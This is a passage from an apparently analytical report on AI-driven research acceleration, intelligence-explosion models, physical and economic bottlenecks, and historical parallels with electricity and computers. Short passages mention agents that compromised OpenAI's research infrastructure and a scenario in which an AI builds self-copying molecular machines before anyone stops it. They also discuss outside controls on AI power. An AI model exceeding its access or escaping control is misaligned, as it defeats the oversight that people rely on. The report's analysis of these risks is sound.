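That calculation begins after AI has taken over all AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the period before then, when people still do some of it. He assumes that research consists of many tasks, all of them essential, and that AI can do a share α of them. Even with unlimited AI labour, a staff of L people would have to do the rest. The most research they could produce is

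L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. The table gives this maximum as a multiple of what the same staff could produce without AI. The first value of σ is the one that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy, and the second is Tadepalli's.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 367 |
| 99% | 720 | 134,000 |

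These multiples are much larger than those in the weak-link formula for the economy, which gives only 2.7 for 90% automation at σ = 0.3. They differ because the weak-link formula leaves people idle when AI takes over their work, while Tadepalli moves all of them to the remaining tenth of the tasks, which then gets ten times as much human labour. This is plausible in a laboratory, since a researcher who no longer writes code can plan experiments instead, but it assumes that everyone is equally good at every task.

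The maximum also assumes unlimited AI labour, so a real laboratory would achieve far less. Total research effort can't exceed the human staff plus the AI staff. If the AI did as much work as ten times the human staff, output could rise at most elevenfold, even where the table gives a higher maximum. At 90% automation and σ = 0.61, AI labour equal to a thousand times the human staff would raise output only about 200-fold.

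For a software intelligence explosion, AI must therefore keep taking over tasks, or people become the bottleneck. It must also need less and less compute to run, or the company will spread a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks. People always do some of the work in Tadepalli's model, and that work limits research at any moment. But the limit rises as their share shrinks, and it can rise fast enough for an explosion. If AI stopped at 99% of tasks, the company would get one very large increase in research effort, and then progress would slow as ideas became harder to find.

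To estimate how fast AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates that each doubling brings 60% of the remaining human work within AI's reach. On his central estimates, AI takes over tasks more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. The elasticity σ, which dominates the debate about economic growth, hardly matters here. Even if it were zero, so that no task could make up for any other, his estimated rate would still be about a third faster than required.

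That conclusion relies heavily on METR's tasks, whose lengths Tadepalli uses to represent AI research in general. These tasks are software and research problems with a definite end. Deciding which line of research to abandon doesn't have a length in the same sense, and a model's time horizon could keep doubling without the model getting better at such decisions.

It is less clear whether cost would prevent an explosion. Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed for a given task falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Comparing the two rates on a logarithmic scale gives a return of 1.07, barely above the 1 needed for an explosion. When he varied all his inputs across the published range of evidence, 49% of the combinations produced an explosion, though he warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. In four-fifths of the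 combinations, cost was a tighter constraint than the tasks AI couldn't do.

### The strength of the loop today

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask whether the loop in which AI speeds up AI research is already strong enough to sustain itself without more staff or chips. Their test is whether the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

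They set the return to research effort at 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also tripled. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. A 2.7-fold increase in efficiency has added about 6.5 points to the index. The remaining number is the percentage increase in research that a company gets from each point. For the product of these three numbers to exceed 1, that increase must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to pass this threshold Anthropic would have to get over 15% more research done with the newer model.

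Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9% per point. Anthropic's models rose 16 points between early 2025 and the survey in which its staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which matches a 9% gain compounded 16 times. The staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

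The conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms as a whole become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If that estimate is right and their other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the loop already sustains itself. Both their calculation and Tadepalli's depend on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli finds that knowing the rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all his other inputs together.

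Even a self-sustaining loop might run for only a short time. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, and that AI can improve only one. If their computing costs add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each process according to

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂,

which is the formula for houses built from design and construction. Unlimited progress on the second process leaves A no higher than A₁. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If it now uses 50% of a chip's capacity, perfect code could only double its speed.

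### The duration of each round

In the equation that Chan and colleagues use, the acceleration reaches tenfold after 17 months and becomes infinite after about 19. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the infinity is probably an artefact of treating improvement as continuous, as if each gain immediately helped to produce the next. Real improvements come in rounds, because a company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before that model can help with its successor.

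If the first round of AI research takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years. This sum never exceeds four, so infinitely many rounds fit into four years. But if every round takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year, and capability stays finite however much each round adds.

Training is the most likely cause of such a minimum. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software quality doubles every two weeks once progress is ten times faster, but training a leading model can take three months or more. A company could avoid part of the delay by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained, or by making training faster. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how far either method can go.

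Growth could still be very fast even if each round of research had a minimum length. If every three-month round doubled efficiency, a year would bring a sixteenfold gain, compared with roughly threefold now. Ord considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaced human researchers, continue at a high but steady percentage rate, and finally level off. He lists possible reasons for the levelling off, including the physical limits of silicon chips and a lack of training data on skills that people never write down. Some of these limits can't be exceeded with a particular kind of chip or algorithm, but a new kind could raise them. The paper doesn't estimate how far above today's AI any of the limits is.

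### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, though he calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models. Millions of automated researchers would soon be waiting for chips to test their ideas.

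Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that faster thinkers would need fewer and smaller experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu have since tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power by studying how companies responded when the relative prices of the two changed. Their estimates of the elasticity of substitution range from zero, at which extra researchers are useless without extra chips, to above 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

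How much AI can speed up AI research depends mostly on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If they can, AI researchers could test thousands of ideas with little compute. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones, and better methods might let them extrapolate further. But if a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, more efficient algorithms don't help. The same improvement that reduces the compute an experiment needs also lets the company train a larger model, which then needs a larger experiment. Chan and colleagues conclude that under this assumption the available data rule out a software intelligence explosion.

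There is some evidence that scale matters a great deal. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that the researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. If only these other gains continued with a fixed stock of chips, Tadepalli's return of 1.07 would fall to about 0.1, and software alone could not drive an explosion.

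Cunningham and colleagues suggest in reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well at a constant size. This is reasonable, but no leading laboratory has done this, because none has had to.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that new security rules restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026. Over the following week, researchers cut their chip use for models of that class by 59%, but increased it for other models by enough to offset about 85% of the fall. Staff evidently had many other experiments waiting and too little computing power to run them all, though this doesn't show how much the extra experiments were worth.

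### Data

A model also needs data to learn from. Chan and colleagues report that from about 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Human experts can write demonstrations for models to copy, but this becomes difficult once a model is better than the experts.

Companies have got around the shortage in subjects where a computer can check the answer, by having a model attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed. Progress since then fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, but that measure had too little early data for the result to be conclusive.

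AI research is one of these favourable subjects, at least in part. An agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it has become faster. Biology has no equivalent, because experiments have to wait for cells to grow or respond. This supports the conclusion of Forethought's paper on data that a data shortage would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. It also suggests that AI's capabilities could develop unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI needs only the narrow kind to speed up its own development, so a company could have AI that improved its own training at an accelerating rate but still struggled to run a hospital ward.

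### Coordination

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicted growing friction, which would appear as a low λ in the equation for acceleration. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times as much research effort would make progress only ten times faster. An explosion would still be possible if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew slowly enough, but it would be much weaker.

Anthropic has already run into this kind of friction. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that human review became a new bottleneck as engineers produced more code with the company's Claude models. Staff also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

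But some of the friction can be removed. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change, and calculates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. At OpenAI, researchers post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels because agents solve the problems, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. Lambert is probably right that losses grow with the number of agents, but it is unknown how quickly, because the published values of λ were estimated for human researchers, who can't share everything they know by copying a file.

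### Human direction

People still decide what AI researchers should work on. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, and that people intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If this kind of judgement is a fixed share of research, then it puts a hard limit on research effort under Tadepalli's formula.

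Anthropic tested whether Claude is acquiring such judgement. It deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly, showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. The best model won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, models won only about 20%. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that the models improved, but not that Claude has better judgement than the staff, because it was measured only on moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

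In a larger experiment, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: how a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

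Anthropic argues that it wouldn't matter much if AI agents lacked judgement, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, people could spend all their time on the few decisions that need human judgement while agents did the rest. This is a good argument for a large speed-up, but it doesn't establish an explosion, which requires the human share of the work to keep shrinking.

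Companies may also keep people in charge on purpose. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI paused one form of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. If companies and governments enforced a rule that people must approve each new model, every round of improvement would take at least as long as the approval, however capable the models became.

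### What the companies' records show

In May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks productivity almost certainly rose less than the number of lines merged, and expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

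Claude's progress on well-defined problems is more striking. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Its best model made the program about three times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The goal and the measure of success are fixed in advance, so the task tests the part of research in which context matters least.

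Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. AI led or closely collaborated on more than 90% of the company's AI research and development, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

OpenAI describes a similar change. At the start of 2026 its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August that researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the whole research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. Experiments per researcher reached a record, although the company had also acquired many more chips. OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled person a few days.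 It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It also expects overall progress to lag behind these figures, because the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

It is harder to establish how much faster overall progress has become. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, disputes Anthropic's account. Redwood guesses that the pace of AI progress would double if research staff worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had said that a doubling would take roughly ten times the improvement it observed, which Redwood reads as staff working about 40 times as fast. If progress rises with the speed of labour to some fixed power, the survey's fourfold gain for staff would make progress 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess, but only 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's.

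METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October, mostly thanks to AI. This is closer to Redwood's figure, though it concerns later models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations. A doubling also doesn't mean that an explosion has begun, because a company can work twice as fast even if each further gain in capability adds less than the last.

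### Why the share of code is not the pace of progress

Anthropic's own figures illustrate why lines of code are a poor measure of human or AI work. If engineers merge eight times as many lines as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of them, the other 20% is 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to type more now than they did before they had Claude. Anthropic explains that the remaining 20% includes files that other programs generate.

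AI also makes code so easy to produce that people ask for code they would never have written themselves. Redwood Research estimated that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because much of the code would have very little value. Some of the new work is useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. It didn't save Anthropic four years of work, though, because nobody would have spent that long on it.

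Progress can also accelerate when AI writes almost none of the code. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when Claude still wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason through problems step by step, which suggests that a new method caused it.

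A better measure would track how much computing power a company needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and compare how fast this falls with the growth of the company's staff, chips and AI labour. If the need for computing power fell at an accelerating rate while those inputs grew steadily, research would be becoming more productive. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish these figures, along with the share of technical advances that came from AI. They have found no data on how much companies spend on running AI for research, the input that is changing fastest. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reports on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its computing power. These reports would help, but they would not measure how fast the results of research improve.

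To find out what limits progress, a company would have to run experiments on itself. It could give the newest model to some research teams and the previous one to others, with the same number of chips, and compare their results after several months. That would avoid relying on people's estimates of their own productivity, which were too high in trials with software developers. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. If extra AI labour helped only the teams that also received extra chips, chips would be the bottleneck. They admit that this would be expensive, and propose asking research managers instead how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

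## Whether a capable system can supply its own context

If a shortage of chips limits AI research, a sufficiently capable AI might learn to make chips. This possibility is the strongest objection to a hard ceiling. Software's value now depends on labour, factories and electricity that people supply. If a system could supply these itself, the human supply would no longer limit it.

### Machinery made of proteins

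Yudkowsky gave the most extreme version in 2017, in MIRI's reply to Chollet. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the chain. The inverse problem is to find a chain that will fold into a chosen shape. Yudkowsky asked why an agent that had solved this inverse problem would still need most of what the human economy produces. It could build its own biology, then other molecular machinery, and eventually von Neumann machines, which make copies of themselves. He compared Chollet's view to the claim that no chimpanzee's descendants could ever expand their economy faster than the supply of chimp food.

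The argument assumes at least five steps. The agent must design proteins that work together as a machine, and it must get the design right with few experiments. Somebody must make the first molecules, because software cannot do physical work by itself. The resulting machines must then find materials and energy and copy themselves without the laboratory that made them. And the process must become self-sufficient before anyone stops it. Yudkowsky defended none of these steps in detail. Progress on the first step has not yet brought the others. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins, but protein designers still need laboratories to make and test their proteins.

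Living cells show that the fourth step is possible in some form. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* that the fastest algae and cyanobacteria double every couple of hours. But these cells can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances, so they couldn't run an economy. Artificial molecular machines might do both, but they would need batteries and cables, which would be subject to the same physics as ours.

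### Robots that build robots

Binder's own version, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), is slower and needs no molecular machinery. It starts from AI that can do any job a person could do remotely. That would include controlling robots, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since they began handling radioactive material that way in the 1940s. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. Once factories can make robot workers as well as machines, a shortage of people no longer limits production.

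A simplified economy with one industry shows how Binder calculates the speed of growth. Suppose that each dollar of output uses up a dollars of materials and d dollars of worn-out equipment, and that producing a dollar of output per year takes b dollars of equipment. If the economy reinvests everything that remains, it grows at the rate

g = (1 − a − d) / b.

With a = 0.5, d = 0.1 and b = 0.5, g is 0.8 a year, so output doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.8 years, or about ten months. Binder does the same calculation for roughly 400 industries, using US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. The first two rows below come from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the third from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* and the last from Part 4.

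| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Present production methods, all output reinvested | 9 to 14 months |
| Present methods, part of output consumed | 14 to 26 months |
| Methods adapted for speed, all output reinvested | 4 to 8 months |
| Energy supply alone, with advanced solar technology | 10 days to a month |

Each industry in these tables needs fixed amounts of everything it buys and can't substitute one input for another, so σ is zero, the harshest possible assumption about weak links. Growth is still explosive, because the economy can make more of every input. A low σ therefore creates a ceiling only if something essential is also impossible to reproduce.

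The need for human work is one possible limit on growth. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Binder assumes that all displaced workers can retrain, whereas Jones and Tonetti, whose figure is less than fourfold, assume that they stay idle.

Natural resources are another limit. Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more land or minerals. Binder finds that even large increases in the cost of mining would slow growth very little, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Land does set a hard limit on solar power. By the figures in Part 4, panels covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000 terawatts,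 more than 300 times the 18 that the world uses now. An economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in under nine years.

Energy also limits the speed of growth. A solar panel must first generate as much energy as it took to make, and if this takes T years, a solar-powered economy can't grow faster than 1/T a year. With present technology, T is about 1.6 years once all the supporting industries are included. Binder sketches a much lighter panel, a plastic film that rolls out over the ground and lasts one year instead of 25. It would take about ten days to generate the energy needed to make it, along with its batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line. Allowing for the factories and for delays in production raises the minimum doubling time to 16 days. Better engineering can't reduce this indefinitely, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic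 minimum energy, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. Binder also thinks that robots and chips, which have long supply chains, could limit growth more than energy does.

### How slowly it would start

Binder expects the transition to an economy that doubles every year to take several years, because today's factories make few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build more. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second time.

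In Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision gear units, and the world's present supply would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually more than two years in the West. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

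Even ten million robots a year would be a modest addition to the labour force. If each robot worked around the clock and replaced four people, a year's production would do the work of 40 million people, or roughly 1% of the world's workers. Denain and Rivière assume that people manage the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building other robots, so later growth could be faster. But given their figures, robots are unlikely to transform the physical economy within months of a breakthrough in AI.

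Readers of Part 1 raised two further doubts. One thought that advanced chip factories would be the main bottleneck. Binder answered that these factories make up a small fraction of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could offset long construction times by building more of them at once. That is reasonable for an economy already designed for growth, but it doesn't show how quickly today's chip industry could expand. Another reader asked who would buy all the output if people still controlled the economy. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand could sustain at least three doublings. After that, much of the growth would have to serve some other purpose, such as an arms race.

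Binder's premise is more doubtful than his arithmetic. He admits that current systems are not close to doing everything people can do, and that he has failed to automate his own job. As a forum user wrote when reposting Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is. Even the possibility counts against Chollet's claim that context imposes a hard limit. The physical limits Binder finds are hard, but they allow an economy many times larger than today's.

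### How far AI has got

A firm organised around AI from the start has no old routines to change, so it could avoid much of the reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. There is little evidence so far that such firms work well. Binder compares watching Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand. Even a competent AI shopkeeper would depend on suppliers, a bank and a landlord, and would have to obey the same laws as its competitors.

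AI is used much more extensively inside the companies that develop it, where, as Binder notes, researchers have largely stopped writing their own code. These companies control their data, their computers and the way work is organised, so they can change all three to suit AI. They still buy chips and electricity from others, using money from customers and investors. A company that kept its best model to itself could avoid waiting for the public to adopt it, but it would need money from somewhere other than that model's customers.

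### Why harm can arrive before the benefits

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers sooner. His slides give the example of a chain with 20 links. Making 17 of them infinitely strong may achieve little because the other three still limit the load, whereas somebody who wants to break the chain needs to damage only one link.

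The house-building firm shows the same asymmetry. Ten times as much design raised its output from 5 houses to 9.1, but a tenth as much would cut it to 0.9. For the whole economy, if software accounts for 2% of costs and σ is 1/2, unlimited software raises output by about 2%. If 99% of software stopped working, output would fall to

1 / (0.98 + 0.02 × 100) ≈ 0.34

of its former level. This exaggerates the damage from a brief failure, because real organisations have backups and can do some work by hand. But it shows why a small share of spending can coexist with a great capacity for harm.

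In computer security, for example, AI now finds software flaws much faster than before. According to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026), Microsoft's security release in November 2026 dealt with 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier. People still have to assess the fixes, test them and install them on working systems. Installing a fix at once may break something, but testing it properly first leaves the flaw open for longer.

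A defender has to deal with every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose that each of n flaws has an independent 0.1% chance of being overlooked. The chance that at least one remains is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 6% for 63 flaws and 71% for 1,235. Real flaws differ in importance, and few organisations use every affected product, so these are not estimates of anyone's actual risk. The flaws also existed before AI found them, and each repair makes the software safer. The danger is greatest in the period between discovery and repair.

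Hurried repairs can do damage too. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), reports that the government and the companies found no sign of a cyberattack. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the security agency's outage on fixes for flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, but the agency described the work as routine maintenance. Officials traced the aviation outage, which stopped flights across the country for more than four hours, to a router installed during a cable replacement. The outages are therefore weak evidence that AI is overwhelming the people who maintain software, but they show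 how much can depend on a single component.

### Defenders and outside controls

Defenders also have AI, and they have some advantages. They can search for flaws before releasing a program, and one good repair protects everyone who installs it. The computer scientist Justin Cappos told the Associated Press that AI is not yet as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. Even if that changes, defenders will still have to test and install the repairs. Observer describes technology staff who must install security fixes, finish existing projects and launch new AI products all at once, with nobody responsible for deciding which comes first. Managers could remove this bottleneck by setting priorities and hiring more people. Jones thinks it would be easy to justify spending $100 billion on AI safety, about a third of 1% of American GDP.

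Outside controls can also make the asymmetry work against an attacker. Most plans to cause physical harm are themselves chains that need money, equipment, materials and network access, so defenders can stop them by breaking one link. A bank can refuse a payment, a supplier can check who is ordering, and a network operator can close a connection. An AI system that needed a laboratory to make its first proteins would face the same obstacles. These controls limit a system's power without limiting its capability. They work less well against harm done entirely through software, which needs fewer outside inputs. Governments can also restrict access to the models. Binder notes that the United States temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

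A government that wanted an automated industry for itself would be harder to restrain. Binder observes that if output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much, including weapons. Rulers who no longer needed taxpayers or soldiers could also ignore their citizens more easily. Binder expects national bans to fail because the factories would move to whichever country allowed them. But factories take years to build and are hard to hide, so other governments would have more time to respond than they would to an attack on software.

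| Limit | Effect on benefits | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and reorganisation | Delay most of the gains | Little, because an attacker can act without them |
| Time to test and install fixes | Delays safer software | Increases it by leaving flaws open for longer |
| Backups and checks on buyers of dangerous equipment | A modest cost | Reduce the damage or block a necessary step |
| Chips, electricity, robots and factories | Limit AI research and economic growth | Limit automated armies, but much less the misuse of existing models |
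| Land and the laws of physics | A ceiling far above present output | The same ceiling, too high to offer much protection |

Slow adoption therefore holds back the benefits of AI much more than the harm. The need for chips and electricity to train more capable models limits both, whatever the models are intended for.

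## The historical record of electricity and computers

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, largely because electricity and computers did. Both technologies improved quickly and spread widely long before they had much effect on productivity. Whether AI will repeat the pattern depends on what caused the delay. Some causes, such as waiting for old factory buildings to wear out, have little to do with software.

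### Electric motors

In 1880 a typical American factory ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. This turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that meant moving materials back and forth across the building.

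An electric motor probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. For years afterwards, owners mostly replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but shafts and belts still carried it to the looms. Engineers later divided machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, and finally gave every machine its own motor, which they called unit drive.

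*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that with unit drive, builders no longer needed walls strong enough to support heavy shafts. They could put up light, single-storey buildings and place machines in the order the work moved. Managers could also alter one department without shutting down the rest.

The economic historian Paul David made the case famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). According to David, electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. The table combines these shares with later ones from David and Wright and from Devine. The productivity figures are also from Devine.

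| Year | Motors' share of factory power | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 factories were more than halfway through the switch to electric power, yet output per hour had grown only about 1.2% a year since 1899, and output per unit of capital had fallen by 30%. Over the next ten years output per hour grew 5.6% a year. The number of motors in use was therefore a poor guide to their value, because most of that value came after firms had rebuilt their factories.

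Owners had good reasons to wait, since an old factory that still worked was usually worth keeping and power from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. Some plants kept their line shafts until the 1960s. In this report's terms, the old buildings caused an adoption delay and expensive electricity was a removable bottleneck, but neither was a ceiling.

Electricity was not the only cause of faster productivity growth in the 1920s. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70% relative to prices within a decade. David and Wright argue that employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, which helped them get more from the new factories. Productivity growth rose in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries, so the causes must have been broad, but that fits both electricity and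 higher wages.

### Computers

In *We'd Better Watch Out*, a July 1987 New York Times review of a book about American manufacturing, the economist Robert Solow remarked in passing, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists named this puzzle the Solow paradox. David answered that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos.

David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from then until 1989. Some economists blamed the slowdown on faulty measurement, and others thought that enthusiasts had oversold computers. David believed that the economy was partway through a change that would take decades, because firms needed new skills, equipment and forms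 of organisation as well as computers.

Part of the puzzle is simple arithmetic. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its own growth rate multiplied by its share of income. David cites estimates by Daniel Sichel that between 1987 and 1993 the stock of computer hardware grew 17% a year and earned 0.9% of national income, while software grew 15% a year and earned 0.7%. Together they added

0.17 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.7 ≈ 0.26

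percentage points a year to growth. Computers were improving extraordinarily fast, but they were too small a part of the economy to move the total much. As David points out, this doesn't explain why productivity growth collapsed, since a small contribution from computers takes nothing away from growth elsewhere.

Labour productivity growth in American business then rose from 1.6% a year between 1990 and 1995 to 2.6% a year between 1995 and 1998, according to official figures quoted by Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000). But Jorgenson and Stiroh traced much of the improvement in total factor productivity to the industries that made computers and chips, whereas electricity had benefited almost every branch of manufacturing in the 1920s. Because so much of the gain in the late 1990s came from making computers, it is weaker evidence that other firms had learned to use them.

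Comparisons between firms provide better evidence on that point, because the technology is similar and the context differs. In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt combined case studies with firm-level statistics and found that spending on organisational change strongly affected how much firms gained from computers. However, firms that reorganise successfully may have better managers, who would have done well anyway. Brynjolfsson and Hitt also found that computers were raising productivity inside firms well before the national statistics improved.

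The surge was also short. *A retrospective look at the U.S. productivity growth resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2008) projected that private-sector productivity would grow about 2.4% a year over the next decade, even though information technology had become less important since 2000. Actual American growth was well under 2%. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) reports that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In Australia it fell from 2.2% a year to 1.2%. The surge of the 1920s, by contrast, began an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. A surge that fades after ten years looks more like a one-off gain, after which growth again depends on what computers can't do. The slowdown doesn't show whether those other constraints are permanent.

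### Investment that the statistics miss

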